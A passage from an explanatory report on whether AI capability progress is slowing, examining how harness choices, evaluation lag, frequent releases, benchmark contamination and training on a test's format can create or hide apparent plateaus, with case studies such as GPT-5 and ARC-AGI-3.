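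A plateau is even harder to explain as an effect of the scale when several benchmarks flatten together. Suppose the best scores on ten established benchmarks range from 20% to 85%, and all ten stop rising within the same few months. For the scales to be the cause, each would have to be compressed at a different score, right where its best model was. A more plausible artifact would be a shared change in how evaluators ran the tests.

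## Matching test conditions, dates and comparison models

Evaluators can unintentionally lower a whole batch of new scores, for instance by moving to a harness that gives models less memory. A small gain between two models is weak evidence of a slowdown until someone has checked that both were tested under the same conditions, that their dates are right and that the older model is a sensible comparison.

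### Seven conditions that change scores

Most figures in the table come from Epoch AI. The tools figure comes from Cursor's experiment with a sealed test environment, and the attempts figure is a calculation.

| Condition | What can differ | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Four common versions of GPQA Diamond word the instructions differently and set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1. | gpt-oss-120b averaged 74% to 80% under different settings, a range that chance could explain. |
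| Harness | One harness may give the model better instructions or a better way to edit files than another. | Changing it moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. |
| Tools | Some evaluators let the model search the web. | Blocking most look-ups cost Claude Opus 4.8 14 points on SWE-bench Pro. |
| Token budget | Some providers cut replies off early. | gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and several providers allow fewer. |
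| Attempts | Evaluators may average several attempts or keep the best. | A 20% success rate becomes 67% if the best of five attempts counts. |
| Provider | The same model may run with different bugs, limits and interfaces. | The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench from the interface alone. |
| Scoring | On some benchmarks a second model grades the answers or plays the part of a user. | Epoch AI says the choice of that model can matter a lot, but gives no figure. |

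A score from "five trials" is easy to misread because it can be either the average or the best result. Averaging makes the score less noisy without changing its expected value. But if a model has an independent 20% chance of solving each task on every attempt, keeping the best of five results per task raises its expected score from 20% to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Giving two models the same token budget is a different comparison from giving them the same amount of money. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* puts the cost of processing a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5. For the same money, GPT-5 can therefore process about eleven times as many tokens.

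Even the set of tasks may differ. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems. A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solves.

Companies also change their own testing methods between releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of those 500 tasks and gave it a planning tool. It tested Claude 4 on all 500, without the planning tool and with reasoning turned off. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on and averaged 25 trials, and it tested Claude Mythos Preview at maximum reasoning effort and averaged five trials. If Opus 4.6 ran at a lower effort, part of Mythos Preview's 13-point lead comes from the effort setting.

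Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and using the best commercial products to find out what the frontier can do. Adapting the harness to each model brings out more of the model's ability, but the evaluator may end up tuning the harness to the test.

### ARC-AGI-3 on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

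On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
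| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. When effort is matched, changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. A bigger budget doesn't explain this, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

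Only the 62.7% score is comparable with earlier models' scores from the Standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on that harness, so the gain is 55 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% score circulated alongside Sol's 7.8%, which suggests a gain of 92 points. TNW had published that comparison itself. About 37 of those points come from the change of harness.

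OpenAI had found the same effect with Sol two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out each game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra confirm that these settings greatly affect scores.

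Mixing harnesses can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort on the Standard harness, almost the same as Sol's 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. A chart with only those two points would show almost no progress, although Astra was far ahead of Sol whenever both used similar harnesses.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparisons because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that its customers get them with this feature switched on. If newer models depend more on retained reasoning than older ones do, an unchanged harness will also distort the trend, lowering the newer models' scores more and making progress look slower than it is.

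The best remedy is to run both models on both harnesses, and the published results for Sol and Astra come close to this. At maximum effort with retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% and Astra 98.6%, a gain of 60 points. Sol played the public games, while Astra played a partly private set. On the official harness, Sol had scored lower on that set than on the public games, so the true gain is probably larger. Astra is therefore much better than Sol on either kind of harness.

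Comparisons with people need matching conditions too. ARC Prize also ran Astra on a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. The human testers had no such tool, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### How late results flatten the end of a chart

Even correctly matched scores can take months to appear on a chart. The delay between a model's release and its first reliable score, called evaluation lag, has several causes.

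Leaderboards lack scores for some models. When Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Claude Fable 5, Astra's main competitor, had no published result. Epoch AI has no scores on the benchmarks it runs itself for models such as PaLM and Gopher, which their developers used only internally.

Early results may also be too low because of the hosting problems that affect new models most. Epoch AI counted refused requests, empty replies and cut-off answers as wrong in its experiment with providers, but it normally removes such errors before reporting a score on its public leaderboard. An evaluator in a hurry might report a score without removing them.

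Companies sometimes delay releasing models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities before its public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it the following April. At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, a four-month difference in date amounts to almost 5 points.

Even careful tables often differ slightly on dates. One of Epoch AI's tables dates the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March, and another to 9 April. Plotting results by test date instead of release date causes larger errors.

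A hypothetical timeline shows how these delays affect a chart. Four models come out three months apart, and each scores 4 points more than the one before it.

| Model | Release | True score | Result appears | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 100 | February | 1 month |
| B | April | 104 | June | 2 months |
| C | July | 108 | November | 4 months |
| D | October | 112 | April | 6 months |

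At the end of December, D has no result yet. A chart by release date rises to 108 in July and then stays flat for almost six months, although the best model has reached 112. On a chart by test date, the results are four and then five months apart, so progress seems to slow down. A constant lag between release and testing would only shift that chart to the right. If a faulty provider had lowered C's first score to 105, the latest gain on either chart would be 1 point instead of 4.

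D's result fills the gap in April, but by then newer models may not have results yet, so the flat end can keep moving forward in time without disappearing. Redrawing the chart as it looked a year ago, using only the results that had appeared by then, can test for this. If that chart also ends in a flat stretch that later results filled, the current flat stretch may well have the same cause. It also helps to end the trend line at the newest tested model's release date instead of extending it to today.

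### Frequent releases and small steps

A new model usually shows a smaller gain over last month's best model than over last year's. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, scores rise 1.9 points in seven weeks. If companies released only one record-setting model a year, each would score 14 points higher than the last and look like a major advance, even though yearly progress would be the same.

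Small steps are also hard to measure. The 90% interval for o3's ECI is 5 points wide, more than twice the usual seven-week gain. Comparing each new record with the best score from a year earlier gives a gain large enough to stand out from this uncertainty.

Version numbers are a poor guide to which models to compare, since companies choose them. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have named o3 "GPT-5". The step from GPT-4 would then have been 21 ECI points, and the model released as GPT-5 that August would have looked like an ordinary update. Evans (2025) similarly thinks GPT-5 disappointed people partly because OpenAI didn't call it 4.6.

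### The plateau claims after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article published that day, described a shift from giant leaps to incremental gains as a defining feature of the AI industry. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall.

The critics had different grounds. Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, told Obsolete that he had compared the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 42 points higher than GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-4. On HumanEval, a coding test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

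Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote in *GPT-5* that the model was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* summarises an article that the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote for The New Yorker. He argued that larger pretraining runs no longer improved models as much as they once had, and that companies had turned to post-training, which brought narrower improvements.

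The maximum scores on both tests limit how much improvement Wilkins's comparison can show. After GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, only 7 to 9 more points were available because some of the test's questions are faulty. On HumanEval, 33 more points were available, and GPT-5 gained 26 of them. That cut the failure rate to a fifth of GPT-4's, a larger proportional reduction than GPT-4 made when it cut GPT-3's rate to a third.

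The step looks much larger on a test where scores have more room to rise. According to Obsolete, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of SWE-bench Verified and GPT-5 solved 65%. A better harness would probably have raised GPT-4 Turbo's score, because Epoch AI finds that harnesses matter most for weaker models. But an effect as large as the one Epoch AI measured would explain only a small part of the 62-point gap.

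Marcus's comparison with Grok 4 has a different weakness, which is that a month is too short for steady progress to show. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives ECI scores for GPT-5 and for the models people compared it with:

| Earlier model | ECI | Days before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead | Lead converted to a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.80 | 877 | 24.2 | 10 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 113 | 3.2 | 10 |
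| o3-pro | 148.75 | 58 | 1.3 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 147.42 | 29 | 2.6 | 32 |

Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 suggests a sudden acceleration, while comparing it with o3-pro suggests a slowdown, although Grok 4 and o3-pro came out only a month apart. Neither rate is strong evidence of a change in pace. The 90% interval for o3-pro runs from 146.90 to 153.68, so the data don't establish that GPT-5 was better. In a later edition of the index, o3-pro scores 147.51, which would double GPT-5's lead over it.

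The rate of 10 points a year since GPT-4 is lower than the recent trend because it includes the flat year after GPT-4's release. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to GPT-5, the index rose by 23 points in 17 months, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds that the pace rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

Time horizons allow a comparison over the whole period. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's 50% horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. According to METR estimates cited by Obsolete, GPT-3 could handle tasks of nine seconds, GPT-4 five minutes and GPT-5 two hours and 17 minutes.

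Obsolete takes the smaller multiple for GPT-5 as a sign of a relative slowdown, but adds that less time had also passed. GPT-4 came out 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4. The slowdown disappears when the comparison accounts for this difference. The horizon grew by a factor of 36 (5.2 doublings) in the earlier period and by a factor of 25 (4.6 doublings) in the later one. It therefore doubled every 6.6 months in the earlier period and every 6.2 months in the later one.

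As a rough rule, a 5-point increase in ECI goes with a doubling of the horizon. By that rule, GPT-5's horizon should be about 1.6 times as long as o3's and 1.2 times as long as o3-pro's. The same rule gives GPT-5 a horizon 29 times as long as GPT-4's, which is reasonably close to the measured factor of 25.

Epoch AI also compared the two steps on ordinary benchmarks, choosing well-known tests from each period that the older model had struggled with, and found large improvements both times. Using such tests avoids the ceilings in Wilkins's examples, but a low starting score leaves room for a large gain whether or not progress has slowed. The comparison is therefore good evidence that both steps were big, but it can't reliably show which was bigger. For some tests, Epoch AI had to use a later version of GPT-4, which makes the gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 look smaller.

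Some of the early disappointment also came from not knowing which model had answered. In ChatGPT, a router chose how GPT-5 handled each question. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort topped the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a model-testing company, while at minimal effort it ranked below GPT-4.1. Two people who asked "GPT-5" the same question could therefore form opposite impressions of progress.

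The critics were right that GPT-5 was a modest step up from o3. It gained 3.2 points in the 113 days between the two releases, compared with the 4.3 expected at 14 points a year. That puts GPT-5 about four weeks behind the trend, if the estimates are accurate enough to detect a gap that small.

They were also right that OpenAI had lost its clear lead. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford notes that the model was about level with Gemini and Grok on GPQA in Epoch AI's tests and did not beat Grok 4 on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Its progress on FrontierMath followed the trend. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* agrees that the model was no big leap, and adds that OpenAI had not scaled up pretraining compute as it had for GPT-4.

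Marcus acknowledged that GPT-5 might be a moderate quantitative improvement. His stronger complaint was that it still failed in the same ways as earlier models, for instance at chess and at understanding images. He also told Newport that he heard few companies say 2025's models were much more useful to them than 2024's. Both complaints can be true even though ECI scores and time horizons increased, because an average can rise while particular weaknesses remain, and better test results don't always make a product more useful.

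Scores in the months after GPT-5's release at first seemed to support the critics. By 17 November 2025 the best ECI score had risen by only a third of a point, to GPT-5 Pro's 150.33. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day and scored 153.99. That brought the gain since GPT-5's release to 4 points in 103 days, or 14 points a year, which matches the usual rate. Given the uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 5 to 30 points a year, so this one result couldn't show whether the critics were right.

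By June 2026, though, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.48, a gain of about 12.5 points over GPT-5 in ten months. That is roughly 15 points a year, so GPT-5's modest step did not start a slowdown on the index.

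## Repeating the trend on questions the models cannot have seen

Many of the benchmarks that feed the ECI have public questions, so contamination can raise newer models' scores without any gain in ability. It can also produce a false plateau. If last year's best model had memorised part of a test and this year's hasn't, the newer model could be much better and still only match its score. A fresh test can reveal either problem by matching an old benchmark with new questions that existing models cannot have seen.

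### Building the test and reading the gap

The builders write new questions the way the original team did, using the same sources, format and rules about what to keep. People who didn't write the questions solve old and new ones without knowing which are which, and the builders adjust the new set until people do about equally well on both. They keep the new questions unpublished and run older and newer models on both sets, with the same harness and at about the same time. Running only the newest model would show how far its score falls on the new questions, but not whether its gain over earlier models is real.

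For each model, the gap is its score on the old test minus its score on the fresh one. Over any period,

gain on the old test = gain on the fresh test + change in the gap

so the change in the gap is the part of the measured progress that doesn't carry over to new questions. In this invented example, each test has 1,000 questions and the models are the best of their year.

| Model | Old test | Fresh test, case A | Gap, case A | Fresh test, case B | Gap, case B |
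|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 58% | 2 |
| 2025 | 70% | 60% | 10 | 59% | 11 |
| 2026 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 60% | 20 |

In case A, every model loses ten points, perhaps because the new questions are harder, but the 20 points of progress remain. In case B, 18 of the 20 points disappear, and the other two could be chance. Someone who tested only the 2024 model would have worried about case A and been satisfied with case B. The models rank the same in both cases, so a stable ranking doesn't show that progress is real.

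The same subtraction can also be used to check a plateau. If scores on the old test stay at 80% for two years while scores on the fresh one rise from 60% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, and the plateau is an artifact of the old test.

The gap in percentage points between old and new scores can also vary across models that have memorised nothing. Suppose the new questions are harder by one unit of log-odds for every model. Models that score 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% on the old test then score about 8%, 27%, 60% and 87% on the new one, so the gaps are 12, 23, 20 and 8 points. The gap in log-odds is 1 for every model, so it is worth calculating the gap on both scales. In case A, the gain in log-odds on the fresh test is 86% of the gain on the old test, and in case B it is 8%.

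Wrong answer keys distort the gap too. If the old test has a noise ceiling of 90% and the fresh one 75%, a model that can solve 40% of the material scores 36% and 30% on them, and a model that can solve 80% scores 72% and 60%. The gap doubles from 6 points to 12 although all the progress is real. Dividing each score by its test's ceiling removes this effect.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten classes. Researchers had tuned their models on both tests for almost a decade, and many people expected the new images to reveal that the models were overfitted to the original ones.

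Scores did fall, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking hardly changed, and the gains carried over:

| Test | Earlier model, original → new images | Later model, original → new images | Gain on original | Gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet, 56.5% → 44.0% | PNASNet, 82.9% → 72.2% | 26.4 | 28.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet, 88.5% → 77.5% | AutoAugment PyramidNet, 98.4% → 95.5% | 9.9 | 18.0 |

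Across all the models, each extra point on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Part of the larger gain comes from measuring in percentage points, because scores on the original CIFAR-10 were already close to 100%. Measured in log-odds, the gains in the table were about 91% as large on the new images as on the original ones for ImageNet, and 87% as large for CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the progress was therefore real on either scale. Recht and colleagues add that tuning might have raised every model's score by a similar amount. Their experiment could not detect this, but it would have inflated the scores without changing the trend.

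The team suspected that the new images were slightly harder. Paid online workers had selected the candidate images that matched each label, and the team had chosen new images that workers selected about as often as the original ones. When the team instead kept only the images that workers selected most often, scores were 2 points higher than on the original test. Switching between the two selection rules changed scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

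Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, explained why careful matching had failed. Only about ten workers had judged each image. The new candidates came from the photo site Flickr, where many images fit their label badly, so when eight of ten workers selected a Flickr image, the high rate was often due to chance. This was less likely for an ImageNet image with the same rate, because it had already passed one quality filter. Matching images by their measured selection rates therefore paired easier old images with harder new ones. With 40 workers per image, the average selection rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias explained all but 3.6 of the 11.7 points that models had lost.

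The same thing can happen to a mathematics test if its builders choose questions by how a few people did on them. Retesting the finished set with different people would show whether it had. An error in difficulty affects old and new models alike, so it matters much less for the trend than for the level.

### GSM1k

Scale AI applied the method to language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems modelled on GSM8K, without help from language models. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out about a third of the problems because the answers differed.

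Several checks suggested that the new problems were similar to the old ones and about as hard. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets. A large drop in another model's score on the new set was therefore unlikely to come from harder questions.

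The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. So the leading models' gains on GSM8K were real, but a chart of small open models could have included several points of false progress. Even models with inflated scores could solve unfamiliar problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

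To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest gaps although it did not assign the text an especially high probability. The team suspects that information about the solutions leaked through a second model, which had graded its reasoning steps during training. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. It seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of that model's data alone, so a strong model may have seen the questions and still be able to solve new ones equally well.

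GSM1k says little about today's models, because the best ones were already above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024.

### Rolling tests

Some benchmarks add new questions as they are published, so nobody has to write a matched set. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming-contest problems with their release dates. Problems released after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends, should be new to it. Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. GPT-4o's score also fell on problems newer than its cutoff. But such drops occurred mainly on problems from the site LeetCode and hardly at all on those from AtCoder. A drop might also mean that the later problems were harder.

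A simple comparison of scores before and after a model's cutoff can mislead badly, as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows with questions about future events. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on events at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the events. A model knows most about the period around its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse for later events even without contamination.

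Their remedy is to compare the model with control models for which nothing special happens on that date:

jump = (model − controls) before the cutoff − (model − controls) after it

The LiveCodeBench analysis used models with 2025 cutoffs as controls. GPT-4o's advantage fell by 9.0 points at its cutoff in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model showed a significant positive jump at any of the other dates. These drops are large compared with the three or four points by which a new model may lead a chart.

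Zhang and Stadie tested newer models on forecasts, using the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probability and the outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. GPT-5.5's advantage over real-time forecasts by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, but only 60 questions lay on one side of that date. A different comparison, with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, found no significant jump for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V3.1, though it could easily have missed jumps smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. Recent contamination therefore looks possible in GPT-5.5 and unproven in the other three models.

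Steady scores across the cutoff also don't prove that a test is uncontaminated. *Test of Time* (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the drop after the cutoff disappeared for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The rewording may have stopped the models from recognising old problems or changed how hard some of them were.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on mathematics competitions within hours or days of the event. They used human contestants' results to compare years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024, a well-known American school competition, than their AIME 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored about 40 points higher. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

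The improvement on newer problems was nonetheless large. On HMMT February 2025, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%. Grok 4 later scored 92.5% and GPT-5 88.3%, compared with 66.8% for the top 1% of human participants. Those two models came out months after the competition and might have seen the problems, but memorisation could explain the whole gain only if it accounted for most of their scores. Scores on proofs were much lower. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-5 had the best result of six models, with 38%.

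Balunovic and colleagues give GPT-5's average of 91.3% over four competitions a 95% interval of 2.4 points either way, treating four attempts at each of 130 problems as 520 independent answers. For predicting how GPT-5 would do on next year's problems, the number of problems matters more than the number of answers, and the interval is closer to 5 points either way. For a single competition with 30 problems, it is about 11 points either way. In the invented example, 30 questions per test would leave the change in the gap uncertain by more than 30 points either way, which is too much to tell case A from case B.

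Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, collect software repairs from GitHub automatically and run every model themselves with the same simple harness. Their benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 projects, compared with 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They conclude that contamination may have inflated some models' scores on the older benchmark. Their quality control is weak, because it relies on a model trained on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified to judge whether each task's tests are fair. That model agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. If SWE-rebench has more faulty tasks, its highest achievable score is lower, which could explain part of the difference in scores.

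New questions don't guarantee room for improvement, either. Akhtar and colleagues give the rolling benchmark LiveBench a saturation index of 0.99 and LiveCodeBench 0.77.

Private test questions don't have to be newer than a model's training data, as long as they stay private. For example, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected main set of FrontierMath in 2026, a result that is hard to attribute to published answers. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check such results and that a benchmark's owner may give only some companies access.

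### When rankings survive and scores collapse

Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes as a general rule that models keep their ranking on close variants of a test, but their scores collapse on structurally new ones. Across 264,761 reworded questions, the rank correlation was above 0.9, which on the measure used means that at least 95% of model pairs stayed in the same order. With new tests, scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro.

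The first half of the rule fits the ImageNet result, but it can't show whether a plateau is real, because the ranking also held in case B, where the gains had vanished. The second half rests on two weak examples. If OpenAI's count of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro is right, even a perfect programmer would get roughly the score that Paul reports as a collapse.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better example of a structurally new test, since it replaced static puzzles with games. But its scores depend on the number of actions, so 84.6% and 0.37% don't measure the same thing. The 0.37% score also dates from the launch in March 2026, six months before GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%.

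A drop on a new test can mean that the questions are harder or that the old score was no longer valid, meaning it had stopped reflecting the ability people thought it measured. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that validity depends on the model as well as the test, because developers optimise models in different ways. Two models may both score 85%, one through broad skill and the other through narrow practice.

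If the new test is simply harder, people and older models should score lower on it too, and two models with the same score on the old test should fall by similar amounts. If people do equally well on both tests and only some models fall, it is more likely that the old test has lost validity. People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the models' low early scores did reflect an ability they lacked. Those scores don't show that the same models' ARC-AGI-2 scores were false, because exploring a game takes a different skill from solving a static puzzle.

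Sometimes a model's answers to the old questions are enough to raise suspicion that the benchmark influenced its training. Land and Bikel looked at questions whose answer keys were probably wrong, where agreeing with the key is no sign of skill. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that rates other models' answers, agreed with the key on 78% of them, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have trained on the answers or on data shaped by the benchmark, but we can't tell which from its responses.

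### How quickly a fresh test ages

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues thought that companies don't usually train on such queries, but they still kept a few GSM1k problems in reserve. Competition problems become public as soon as the event ends. *USA* (2026), a September 2026 paper on training language agents, still used AIME 2025 alongside the 33 problems of HMMT February 2026. For models trained after AIME 2025 became public, it may be no fresher than AIME 2024 was for the models that MathArena flagged as likely contaminated.

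Older models cannot have seen the problems in a new competition, so running old and new models on it would extend the trend by a year. Leaderboards rarely do this. MathArena stops testing a model once the same company releases a better one, which saves money but leaves no scores from older models on the newest problems. Evaluators who want to measure the trend have to run the old models themselves while the companies still offer them.

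Even a test made entirely of new questions can't detect training aimed at a format. A developer who trains a model on 100,000 contest-style problems will raise its scores on last year's contests and next year's by about the same amount. The gap between the two scores stays at zero, and the model really is better at contests, but it may be no better at mathematics that doesn't come as a short problem with a single answer.

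## Looking for training aimed at the benchmark

A model can get better at a benchmark without seeing any of its questions, so a search for copied text won't reveal all benchmark-targeted training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. This kind of search can largely rule out copying, but it can't show whether the tasks taught a general skill or only a routine that scores well on a benchmark.

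### How scores rise without a leak

The simplest way to train for a benchmark is to practise its format. A model may know a fact but still be bad at choosing between four lettered options, and training on a few thousand multiple-choice questions on other subjects can fix that. Developers can also generate many problems that resemble those in the benchmark. How much the resulting gain means depends on how closely the training tasks resemble the test. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well agents learn from experience, has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. The paper warns that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an agent may improve just by reusing a template.

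Reinforcement learning works especially well on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. Benchmark builders also like checkable tasks because they are easy to grade. Benchmarks may therefore overrepresent the tasks on which models improve fastest.

Developers can aim at a benchmark even without test-like training data, by making several versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best.

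These methods can hide a real plateau, but they can also create a false one, because much of the gain from training on a test's format comes only once. Suppose growing ability adds 3 points a year to a test score, and in the second year developers also start training models on the format, which adds another 10 points. The yearly gains are then 3, 13 and 3. The third year looks like a sharp slowdown, although ability grew at the same rate throughout.

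### How much of the newer models' lead was practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) with downloadable weights and 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023 because developers' reports began to mention relevant practices around then. For example, the pretraining data for Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instructions with answers, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

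To compare newer and older models at the same amount of pretraining compute, they fitted the equation

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute and r is the score from guessing. Below the threshold c, a model can only guess, and above it accuracy rises with log C at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

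They then trained every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 problems for school mathematics. They ran each model through its material three times before testing it again.

| Test | Newer models' lead before practice | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |
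| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

About 7% of the lead remained on MMLU and 3% on GSM8K, and neither was statistically significant. Practice helped the older models far more, and some rose by more than ten points from chance level.

After the practice, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, but newer models no longer had an advantage over older ones. The equation explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%.

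Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the lead artificially by giving the practice material to only some copies of the older models. Those copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When all the copies were trained further on the same kind of task, the difference between the two groups fell to 0.6 points on both tests.

Changing the question format had a similar effect. Evaluators normally score ARC and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models led by about one point or less when tested that way. Their leads of 11 and 12 points appeared only when the researchers listed the options with letters. On MMLU, removing the lettered options cut the lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at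 answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

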